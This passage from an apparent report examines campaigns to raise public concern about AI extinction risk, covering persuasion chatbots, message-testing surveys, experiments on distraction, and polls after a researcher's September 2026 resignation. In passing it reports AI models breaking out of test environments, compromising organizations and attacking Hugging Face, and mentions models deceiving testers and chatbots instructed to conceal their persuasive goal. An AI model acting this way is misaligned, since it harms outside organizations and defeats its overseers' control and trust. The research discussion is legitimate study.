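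The single conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, while the eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted them by 0.034. The main difficulty was that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still had not seen a mention by the end. Velez and colleagues had picked basic income partly because there are so many openings to raise it, such as conversations about jobs, money and the effects of AI on work. There are fewer openings to raise human extinction, especially with someone who would rather not discuss it.

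The AI Safety and Governance Fund, a nonprofit, uses a chatbot that openly argues that AI could end humanity and invites people who disagree to send it their objections. It reports that people click on about 5% of the advertisements they see, so nearly everyone who sees one doesn't talk to the chatbot. Those who do are asked afterwards to rate how much it changed their mind, and the average is 4.46 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means completely.

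This score has the same weakness as the self-reports in Wilson's pilot study. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a commenter objected that even a 10 doesn't show that someone was persuaded or will act. The chatbot's creator was optimistic because of people's comments, but acknowledged that some users answer 0 because they already agreed. Some AI safety researchers, the creator added, gave positive scores although they presumably had no need to change their minds.

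Unlike Howe's essay, a chatbot can hold a conversation. In *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat*, a LessWrong discussion, someone working on a similar tool for the website AI Safety Info wrote that they had not managed to make theirs show curiosity about its users. Models tended to become sycophantic or cling to a position, and deep canvassing depends on a listener who does neither.

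### The objection to engineered emotion

Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make an invented danger feel as personal as a real one. This is a serious objection to using it in a campaign, because feeling close to a danger would then be no evidence that it exists. The objection is particularly awkward for people who warn that AI may learn to manipulate humanity.

Others object to the way campaigners choose their messages. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organizations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary on who is making people anxious about AI, reports a more blatant case. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said that a lobbying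 group had offered her a large fee to warn that AI would kill everyone. The script specified which papers to cite and how frightened to look. The group would not say who was paying, and she refused the offer. The story rests on her word, but AI would make such scripts very cheap to produce and to adapt for each viewer.

One reply is that an emotional appeal is acceptable if it is accurate. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A mechanism-based approach to mitigating harms from persuasive generative AI*, distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasoning, from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. Rational persuasion can include emotion. Chen and Eger (2026), in *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, note that an appeal to fear may be reasonable when there is enough evidence of serious danger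 and manipulative when there isn't. They had people judge 1,176 pairs of emotional arguments and background information. People's views on whether an appeal was justified depended most closely on whether its strength matched the evidence and whether it was socially acceptable. They did not necessarily consider stronger appeals less justified.

A story's accuracy is hard to judge when experts disagree about the danger. The climate letters drew on projections from an established simulator but still included invented details, such as great fires in 2039. Researchers have no model of how AI might cause extinction that is as widely accepted. A letter from a child who has lived through an AI takeover would present a disputed possibility as something that had happened. An honest campaigner could disclose this at the top of the letter and include a future that went well, though the climate experiment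 suggests readers might find the good future harder to believe.

The other reply is that people should know what the AI is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this on 1,500 British adults who talked to a persuasive chatbot about public policy. The chatbot shifted their attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent label saying that the content came from AI, which almost everyone already knew. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue for, the shift fell to 6.3 points. These participants also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

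Showing people the chatbot's instructions therefore halved its effect. Some of that loss may have been a reaction to deceit, because the instructions included an order to conceal the chatbot's goal. The AI in the petition experiments had a similar order, and participants learned of its purpose only afterwards. A campaign that never hid its aim might lose less. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not measure how many people would refuse to talk to the chatbot once they knew its goal, and for a subject that people already avoid, those refusals could be the larger loss.

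## Starting with jobs and children instead of extinction

Someone who would never start a conversation about human extinction may talk readily about their job or their child's favourite chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns should begin with near harms, the present or imminent effects of AI on jobs, children, relationships and mental health. The team came from the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to make the public care about AI. They take the danger of extinction seriously and want rules that would reduce it, but doubt that warning people about it will create enough public pressure to get those rules.

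### The case against opening with extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues begin their argument with AI's low salience. Most people tell pollsters they want AI regulated, but few rank it among the main problems of the day. When voters don't press an issue, lobbyists and officials largely decide it between them, and the researchers expect the technology industry to win. They note that several new political action committees are already trying to elect legislators who would rather not regulate AI. PauseAI has met the same problem in Brussels, where a member of the European Parliament told its campaigners that she agreed with them but could not act without public support.

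Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why years of prominent warnings have not produced this support. The first is that people avoid reminders of death, an argument that relies on terror management theory, whose findings have been hard to replicate. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, and the third is that they find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives.

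If some ability of AI systems doubled every six months, it would be 4 times its starting level after one year and 1,024 times after five. Someone who expected each year to add as much as the first would predict only 16 times the starting level after five years. Highly educated people make this mistake too, even when they know about it. Trippenbach and colleagues think it makes scenarios of very rapid progress, such as *AI 2027*, feel unrealistic. It may well explain why some people believe there is plenty of time, though a person can understand doubling and still doubt that AI abilities will keep doubling.

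The lack of personal reference points, which Trippenbach and colleagues also raise in connection with *The Day After*, is a more convincing explanation. But the research behind it mainly shows that people remember information better when they have related it to themselves, and remembering a danger is very different from contacting a legislator about it. The Americans who wrote stories about a day without satellites came to feel closer to an unfamiliar danger, so advocates may be able to supply some reference points without changing the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms operates for AI.

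Near harms are much easier to picture than extinction. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, and his death led to a lawsuit and heavy news coverage in August 2025. Any parent can imagine such a loss. People also judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that this may make such deaths seem more common than they are, but recommend telling the stories anyway. An advocate who objects to exploiting biases will find that uncomfortable, even if the stories are true.

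### A survey in five countries

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But when asked about particular effects, 57% were concerned about what AI would do to jobs and 60% about what it would do to relationships. Among parents, 52% would worry if their child made friends with an AI, and just over two-thirds would worry about a romance. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried about AI in general. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people see AI as one of several forces making life less secure, and seldom as a problem in itself.

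But about 60% of people also say they are concerned about losing control of AI, in this survey and in others, so near harms don't draw more stated concern. If near harms are a better subject for a campaign, it must be because people would do more about them.

To find likely recruits, Seismic sorted the respondents into 20 groups and picked five whose members worried about AI and regularly took civic action. The paper concentrates on two of them, which together represent about 51 million people in the five countries. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot, go to more protests than most people and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians" are somewhat older and better off, sign petitions, and worry about AI in warfare and politics. Starting with such people is a sensible way to build a movement, but they follow the news closely and are already concerned, so a campaign could recruit all of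 them without reaching anyone who avoids the subject.

### Eighteen messages in competition

On 20 and 21 October 2025, the team tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in an online survey. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The team wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

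Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Because people have to choose, they can't give everything a high rating. A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times they saw it. The table gives an invented example in which 100 people each answer one question about the same four messages.

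| Message about | Times shown | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 100 | 40 | 15 | +0.25 |
| Children | 100 | 32 | 18 | +0.14 |
| Inequality | 100 | 16 | 29 | −0.13 |
| Extinction | 100 | 12 | 38 | −0.26 |

The scores add up to zero because every person picks one best message and one worst. A score of zero means people picked a message as best and as worst equally often. It doesn't mean the message had no effect. In the real test, each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the broad ranking is fairly secure for these messages.

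Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second and those about weapons of mass destruction third. People picked messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst more often than as best, and existential risk scored lowest. The three messages about children did about equally well, so the theme seems to work regardless of wording. In focus groups, participants kept bringing up Raine and Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who also died by suicide.

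One message, a very short story about an AI that "was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real", greatly lowered the mental health theme's average. Without it, the average rises to about zero. This is a reason not to invent a dramatic line for an anonymous speaker, but it is weak evidence about storytelling in general, because nobody can become absorbed in a single sentence. With only three messages per theme, one message can change the average a lot, so three different sentences about extinction might have scored noticeably better or worse.

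The ranking also fits the contrast between near harms and distant catastrophes less well than the paper suggests. A weapon of mass destruction built with AI would be a catastrophe, and few people have experience of one, yet the theme ranked above inequality and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute its score to current worries about global security. If they are right, people may be willing to consider a catastrophe as long as the means are familiar, and an advocate could talk about AI and biological weapons without first talking about jobs.

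Age made some difference too. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth of six. People over 65 with adult children responded most strongly to jobs and children. The theme of weapons of mass destruction did best with the oldest respondents and with Donald Trump voters.

### The limits of a forced choice

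Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public", but MaxDiff can't show this because it only compares messages with one another. Suppose 2% of people would sign a petition without any message, 12% after a message about jobs and 9% after one about extinction. If respondents knew this and chose accordingly, the extinction message would come last even though it more than quadrupled signatures. It would also come last if it put people off and cut signatures to 1%, so the MaxDiff results would be the same in both cases.

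In the invented example, extinction has the worst average score, but 12 people in 100 find it the most compelling of the four messages. A campaign that needs a few thousand committed volunteers might do better with a message that deeply moves that minority than with one that everybody finds fairly compelling.

People in the test predicted which message would move them, and they may have simply chosen the statement they already agreed with. Nobody signed anything, which is a reason for caution because in the British petition experiments, the strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures.

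The team's own focus groups give a similar reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A worker who thinks this way might find a message about jobs very compelling and respond by retraining instead of acting politically. Children may therefore be a better campaign theme than jobs, even though jobs scored higher.

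A randomized experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would show each person a message about jobs, children, extinction, or an unrelated topic, offer everyone the same petition, and compare how many people in each group signed. To learn which messages people avoid, they could also run the messages as advertisements and compare the clicks.

### Searches for extinction and for suicide

The paper's other evidence about behaviour comes from Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a phrase. Between August 2021 and September 2025, worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. They hardly changed around the Bletchley Park summit, an international meeting on AI safety in Britain that November. Searches for "AI suicide" rose in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, after reports of the deaths of a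 Belgian man, Setzer and Raine respectively. The last rise was by far the largest, and searches for "AI regulation", previously near zero, rose with it.

A month before the news about Raine, Seismic predicted in its press release *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) that a single scandal involving children, elections or relationships could cause a surge of public engagement, and the timing counts in the team's favour.

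The charts are still weak evidence about what mobilizes people. Google Trends sets the busiest point on a chart at 100 and scales everything else to it instead of reporting the number of searches, so one enormous peak makes all the other lines look flat. The choice of phrase also matters, because someone alarmed by the 2023 statement might have searched for one of the scientists who signed it, and someone who types "AI suicide" may be following a news story or looking for help.

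The connection with regulation also rests on one episode. The deaths reported in 2023 and 2024 raised searches for "AI suicide" but did not visibly raise searches for "AI regulation". Raine's case involved a lawsuit, and other AI news that month may have contributed to the rise in searches for "AI regulation". Searches for "AI extinction" also rose slightly in August 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues treat this as a by-product of the interest in suicide, but if people did go from reading about a chatbot to wondering about extinction, it would be a small sign of the spillover they hope for.

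They concede that search data are volatile and may not predict lasting mobilization, and they suggest using campaign groups' membership and donation records instead. A researcher's resignation in September 2026 and that month's polls provide a later test of whether news about extinction can also move the public.

AI has meanwhile become harder to call a minor issue. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration or energy security. The question's wording probably matters, because when Swedes rated current problems in March 2026, AI came 15th out of 19.

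### Whether one fear crowds out another

Many critics of extinction warnings have the opposite worry to Seismic's, that the warnings draw attention away from discrimination, misinformation and other harms AI is causing now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments on 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

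Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

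In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their ratings of its ability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. The corresponding increases in the third experiment were 0.25 and 0.12 points, though the smaller one could be due to chance once the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

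Only the second experiment showed any sign of distraction. People who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. In the larger third experiment, their ratings were 0.11 points higher, well within the range of chance. People in that experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read.

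This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about present harms. It persuaded some opponents, or at least confirmed a change of mind they had already had. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who used to argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and now says he was wrong. He distinguishes individual opinions from the coalitions that lobby governments, but thinks that even in lobbying, people worried about safety and people worried about ethics have benefited from each other's work.

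The experiments provide less evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that they leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even if citizens can worry about both problems at once, a ministry with ten specialists can't assign all of them to both.

Seismic's strategy also depends on the reverse effect, that of worrying about jobs on concern about extinction, and a commenter under the LessWrong post warned against assuming it. If worrying about extinction doesn't reduce concern about jobs, it doesn't follow that worrying about jobs leaves concern about extinction intact, let alone increases it. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read about immediate harms and asked it about existential risk, but their article only reports tests of the existential headlines' effects. They have made the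 data public, so somebody could test the reverse effect. They also asked some participants about signing a petition for responsible AI development, but the article doesn't give those results, which would be even more useful to campaigners.

Surveys show that the two kinds of worry go together. In *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, Americans who agreed that AI poses a significant danger also tended to agree with concerns about bias and privacy. On a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement was 1.2 for the danger and 1.4 for the ethical concerns. A coalition therefore looks feasible, but the correlation doesn't show that a campaign about one concern would increase the other, since some people may just worry about everything.

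### From chatbot rules to catastrophe

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about near harms will lead to laws that also address extinction risk, but they don't claim that people who start with near harms will come to fear extinction. When many groups are angry about different effects of AI, politicians have a reason to act, and the laws they pass may be broader than the complaints that prompted them. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one lasting cause.

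One example is the response to suicides linked to chatbots, which could lead to compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability, and protection for whistleblowers. Each could also help against a catastrophe. A regulator that already has inspectors and legal powers can add a new test far more quickly than a government can set up a regulator.

Some measures against present harms transfer to extinction risk better than others. Whistleblower protection transfers easily, since an employee needs it just as much to report a model that deceives its testers as to report one that encourages self-harm. Liability transfers badly to the worst case, because nobody would be left to sue, though it may make companies more careful about smaller accidents. Whether safety tests transfer depends on what they measure and when they are required. A test of how a chatbot answers a distressed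 teenager would not detect a model that can escape from its developer's computers, and a rule that applies only at public release would come too late if the model escaped before then.

Campaigns could also end in measures that calm the public without giving anyone the power to supervise AI companies. Trippenbach and colleagues list age limits for chatbots, parental controls and content warnings as the likely ones. Opponents could also dismiss the whole campaign as a moral panic. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore insist that campaigners must keep connecting each scandal to the need for wider rules, and they acknowledge that success is not guaranteed.

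American unions show how people can be angry about jobs without wanting limits on AI itself. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reported that leaders of many of the largest unions attacked "AI oligarchs" at a rally in April 2026 and called for an equitable rollout with workers in charge. Two months later, Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reported that union leaders who wanted politicians to do more about AI still opposed a moratorium on new data centres. That position makes sense for unions whose members build data centres, because a moratorium might slow the race towards superintelligence but would also eliminate construction jobs.

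The commenter on LessWrong thought that a halt to superintelligence would also postpone mass unemployment, whereas someone who sees unemployment as the main problem will be tempted by solutions that deal only with that. A critic of PauseAI on another forum argued that pausing the largest models would do almost nothing for people with other complaints, while restricting smaller systems such as image generators would do nothing about extinction. The first claim is too strong, since a pause on more capable models would probably slow the automation of office work, but an illustrator whose clients already use an image generator would gain very little from it.

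Support for structural rules may not depend on spillover. In March 2026, the Swedish think tank Futurion repeated much of Seismic's survey with 2,013 people. *Under ytan* reports that their leading worries were about the present, such as AI scam calls and sexualized fake images of children (72% each). Yet three in five Swedes also thought that people would inevitably lose control of AI models smarter than themselves, and 44% wanted to stop the pursuit of artificial general intelligence altogether.

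When Futurion asked which measures the government should take, 50% chose making companies liable for harm and 47% chose an emergency "kill switch". Independent evaluation of large models before release and government licences for training models above a certain size were each chosen by 37%. Only 25% chose controls on the sale of advanced chips, perhaps because the link to what respondents feared was less obvious. A campaign that started from near harms would therefore have to make most Swedes care enough to demand something, but would not have to persuade them that AI might escape human control.

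The American focus groups of summer 2026 tested more directly whether current problems make the warning of catastrophe more credible. Engagious had expected that they would, but conservatives found the warning plausible only after hearing about a real incident. Near harms also had to be ones that people recognised in their own lives. The claim that AI makes people dumber did not move participants, because those who used AI did not think it was having that effect on them. Participants responded much better to the claim that AI is dehumanizing.

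### Campaigns that join the two

Some organizations that talk openly about extinction now begin with familiar concerns and raise extinction later in the same conversation or page. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* gives the campaign group's supporters a script in which they ask what the other person already knows and worries about, discuss what AI can do today, connect it to problems the person cares about, and only then introduce the longer-term danger. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* similarly recommends starting from shared values and speaking plainly and personally.

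ControlAI's sample lines rely on comparisons. One compares AI to facial recognition, which began as a convenience and became a tool of mass surveillance. Another compares it to nuclear reactors, whose safety systems engineers designed before switching the reactors on, since it is too late to add them afterwards. The reactor comparison is better for moving the conversation from near harms to extinction, because it shows why people should act before they can see the harm. The surveillance comparison mostly gives the listener another near harm to worry about.

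Asking first has an advantage over any ranking of messages because it can reveal what a particular person cares about. Jobs may be the best opening for the average American, but a retired grandmother may care more about scams, and a friend can quickly find that out. The method also resembles deep canvassing, but the resemblance ends when the speaker starts reciting prepared quotations. ControlAI suggests answering sceptics with warnings from the heads of AI companies, the approach that failed with the conservatives in the focus groups.

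ControlAI also tells supporters to say that the rules would cover only a small, dangerous part of AI and let useful AI thrive. This should reassure people who like their chatbot. It is less likely to satisfy someone who joined the conversation because they feared losing their job, since useful AI may be what replaces them.

PauseAI's 2026 campaign makes the connection more quickly. *AI is not just coming for your job* opens with companies racing to automate all work and calls job loss "only the tip of the iceberg". It then moves to AI systems that decide who gets a loan, a diagnosis or bail, to systems that can build more powerful AI, and finally to human extinction. It calls for a pause on the most dangerous systems until their builders can prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe. PauseAI's local groups are collecting stories from workers, parents and patients, and forming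 alliances with unions and parents' associations.

Soares worried that listeners can tell when a speaker is hiding their main concern. The page avoids this problem because its title indicates a concern beyond jobs, and readers learn what it is within a few paragraphs. The argument is also coherent, because the ambition to build machines that outperform people at nearly everything threatens both employment and human control. But the page overstates its opening claim that the companies want to automate "every job on the planet". It supports this with OpenAI's definition of its goal, which refers to "most economically valuable work". A reader who notices the difference may trust the part about extinction less.

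One PauseAI campaigner wrote that they had once expected people who joined for other reasons to eventually care about extinction, as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. They changed their mind after thinking about it for about a year at PauseAI. They had persuaded the organizers of a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The campaigner wasn't sure why, but concluded that PauseAI should put extinction first in everything it did and use topical protests mainly to bring it up.

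These attempts are a small sample, and copyright was not among the six themes in Seismic's test. The artists also had a grievance that a pause on future models would not remedy. Parents who want safer chatbots may be easier to recruit, because compulsory testing would address their complaint as well as PauseAI's. PauseAI will learn more from the campaign if it records which concern brought each person in and what they are still doing six months later.

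## A researcher's resignation and the polls of September 2026

Trippenbach and colleagues doubted that warnings of extinction could mobilize the public. In September 2026, a researcher who had just left Anthropic brought such a warning to a far larger audience than the book or the film had reached. Within a week, pollsters were asking Americans whether AI might destroy humanity. The next three months provide the best evidence so far of how people respond when extinction is the top news story, though the evidence is messy because so much else was happening in AI.

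### Two posts on a Tuesday evening

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text. In a thread on the social network X, he announced that he had resigned that day and was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

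Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He didn't think private companies should make that choice alone.

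Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to find one.

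Coxon posted at about 8 p.m. Eastern time on Tuesday 8 September, and Hubinger replied about 80 minutes later, according to the times encoded in the ID numbers X gives to posts. Reports differ from this timeline. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026), a column for the technology newsletter Platformer, implies that Coxon posted on a Monday. Stanciuc says Tuesday but puts Hubinger's reply on the next day.

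The view counts also differ. Resistbot's *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, a petition that a member of the public started on 10 September, gives Coxon's post more than 70 million views. Newton, writing the same day, gives it 159 million and Hubinger's post 41 million. The petition's figure probably comes from an earlier count, so 159 million in about two days is the better figure. A view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several views.

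Still, people scrolling through a feed have not chosen the subject, unlike people who pick up a book or attend a lecture, so some of those who saw the post would never have opened an article about extinction. It is unclear how many, because X tends to show people more of what they already read.

Hubinger's estimate changed as it spread. Hubinger's phrase "within the next decade" means by September 2036. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), a report in a local London newspaper, gave the estimate as a 10% chance by the end of the decade. The petition to Congress used the same deadline and linked the number to Coxon. People who heard the claim second-hand could therefore think the danger was about six years closer than Hubinger had said.

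### Why this warning spread when others had not

Another safety researcher had left Anthropic in February 2026 to study for a poetry degree, distressed by the pace of progress and the company's part in it. Newton recalls that the departure caused only a minor stir. Hubinger had also been posting warnings for years. In a 2022 talk, he guessed that an AI would kill people if it thought it could, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed.

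Coxon's thread had several advantages over an ordinary warning. Like Howe, he gave his name and spoke from his own experience, but he had helped build the models, while Howe had watched the industry from outside. He had also given up his job, so it was harder to think he was just repeating a fashionable worry. And he made an accusation that readers could understand without any background, that of gambling with other people's lives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recently covered some of the same dangers in a blog post called "An Alien Mind", but Newton found its language far less cutting.

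Hubinger's reply may have mattered as much as the thread. A company can dismiss a former employee as disgruntled much more easily than it can dismiss a current senior researcher who says the former employee is right.

None of this fully explains the difference from February, since that researcher was also an insider who gave up a job. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert compares the earlier warnings to matches struck over damp ground. He thinks the ground dried out in 2026, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI announced a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Newton adds that Anthropic's own models had broken out of their test environments and compromised at least three organizations. People who had thought loss of control was science fiction could now read about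 small examples of it in the news.

Comparing Hubinger's warnings from 2022 and 2026 supports Lambert, because the speaker and the message were much the same. But it would be wrong to credit the incidents alone, because in 2022 he was giving a talk and in 2026 he was replying to a post that was already spreading.

Organization also helped. Lambert reports that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting, and suspects he told advocacy groups about his plan and asked them to spread the thread. The same day, Joe Rogan's podcast released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the writing of *AI 2027*. Lambert regards this as normal media work that happened to come at the right moment, and doubts that anyone involved expected the result.

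Newton admits that the thread made little impression at first, because people who follow AI had become used to such resignations. If an experienced reporter could not tell beforehand that it would spread, campaigners should be wary of formulas drawn from it afterwards. For every thread that spreads like this one, there may be dozens of similar ones that nobody remembers.

### What the polls asked

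Public First, a London polling company, began interviewing Americans for POLITICO five days after the thread. The Express Tribune reported the results in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Three more polls followed within two weeks of the first. CBS News reported one in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and YouGov reported another in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The Associated Press conducted the third with the research organization NORC, and Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported it for the AP in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) at the end of the month. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares recent answers with those from 2023. The table paraphrases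 the questions.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Question | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICO/Public First, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 2,064 US adults | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Do you worry that AI will act on its own to harm people? | Americans | Most do |
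| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | How serious are the risks of AI? | Americans | Very serious: Democrats 53%, independents 45%, Republicans 29% |
| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | 24–28 September | How fast is AI developing? | 2,140 US adults | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | US adults | Very 38%, somewhat 35% |
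| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Will AI do more harm or more good in your daily life? | US adults | More harm 53%, more good 34% |
| YouGov | Compared with 2023 | Are you concerned about AI ending humanity? | Americans | Liberals 61%, up from 42%; conservatives 44%, down from 45% |

POLITICO's 63% and Quinnipiac's 73% do not show that fear of extinction rose in the second half of September, because the questions differed. POLITICO asked respondents to rate the size of a risk. Quinnipiac asked how concerned they were about something that could "potentially" happen, which is easier to agree with. A person who thinks the risk is small may still be somewhat concerned about it, given what is at stake.

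Wording also affected the policy answers. When POLITICO asked people to choose between pausing and continuing AI development, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. Many who chose a pause in POLITICO's poll might have chosen something milder given the option. Campaigners who ask for a complete halt have fewer supporters than that poll suggests, but 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

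### Before and after the thread

Polls can show a change in opinion only by repeating a question, and the repeated question that best covers the period before and after Coxon's thread shows almost no change. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that 44% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026 the figure was 55%, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). At the end of September it was 53%, which Quinnipiac calls "little changed". The increase came well before the thread.

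Opinions about the speed of AI development follow much the same pattern. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February, and 64% told AP-NORC in September that AI was developing too fast. The questions differed, and 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC results had an opinion. Excluding the unsure would raise Pew's figure to 75%, so the comparison does not suggest an increase. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' views of AI had worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, and that young adults' views had worsened the most.

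These questions are about AI in general, so somebody could become much more afraid of extinction in September and still expect AI to be useful around the house. The closest trend on extinction is the Existential Risk Observatory's count of Americans who name AI as a possible cause. Its rise in 2026 shows greater awareness, but the period measured includes the whole summer as well as the thread.

Even a jump between 7 and 13 September would have been hard to interpret, because respondents who said AI might destroy humanity could have been reacting to any of several events. OpenAI had published several worried blog posts over the preceding weekend. On 9 September, Anthropic announced that it had hired METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate its incidents. On 10 September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. Senator Bernie Sanders and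 Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence earlier in the month. By the time POLITICO published its results, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all called for slower development.

The thread may also have caused some of the other events, since politicians and executives respond to what the public is discussing. In that case, it would have influenced some people who never saw it. But Hawley had the hack to investigate and Sanders already had a bill, so both would probably have spoken about AI that month anyway.

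A cheap experiment could still isolate the effect of the message. Researchers could show one group Coxon's words with his name and history, a second group the same words from an unnamed critic, a third an account of the Hugging Face attack, and a control group an unrelated post. Many participants would already have seen the thread, but the experiment would at least show whether the resignation adds anything to the effect of the words.

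### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to worry about AI ending humanity. Since then, worry has risen by 19 points among liberals but has not grown among conservatives, according to YouGov, which asked the same question each time. A comparison across three years can't isolate the effect of the thread.

One likely reason is President Trump, who has played down the danger and opposes slowing AI because he thinks China would gain an advantage. That gives his supporters a reason to discount the warnings and his opponents a reason to take them up. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. The messengers may matter too, since conservatives in Engagious' focus groups had shrugged off warnings from AI executives, and a thread by an AI researcher may sound much the same to them.

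Liberals' greater worry about AI does not seem to come from being more impressed by it. In an Economist poll at the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that more Democrats rated AI worse than humans at reasoning than rated it equal or better, while Republicans were almost evenly split. Democrats may worry more about who controls AI than about how clever it is, which is a different fear from the one Coxon described.

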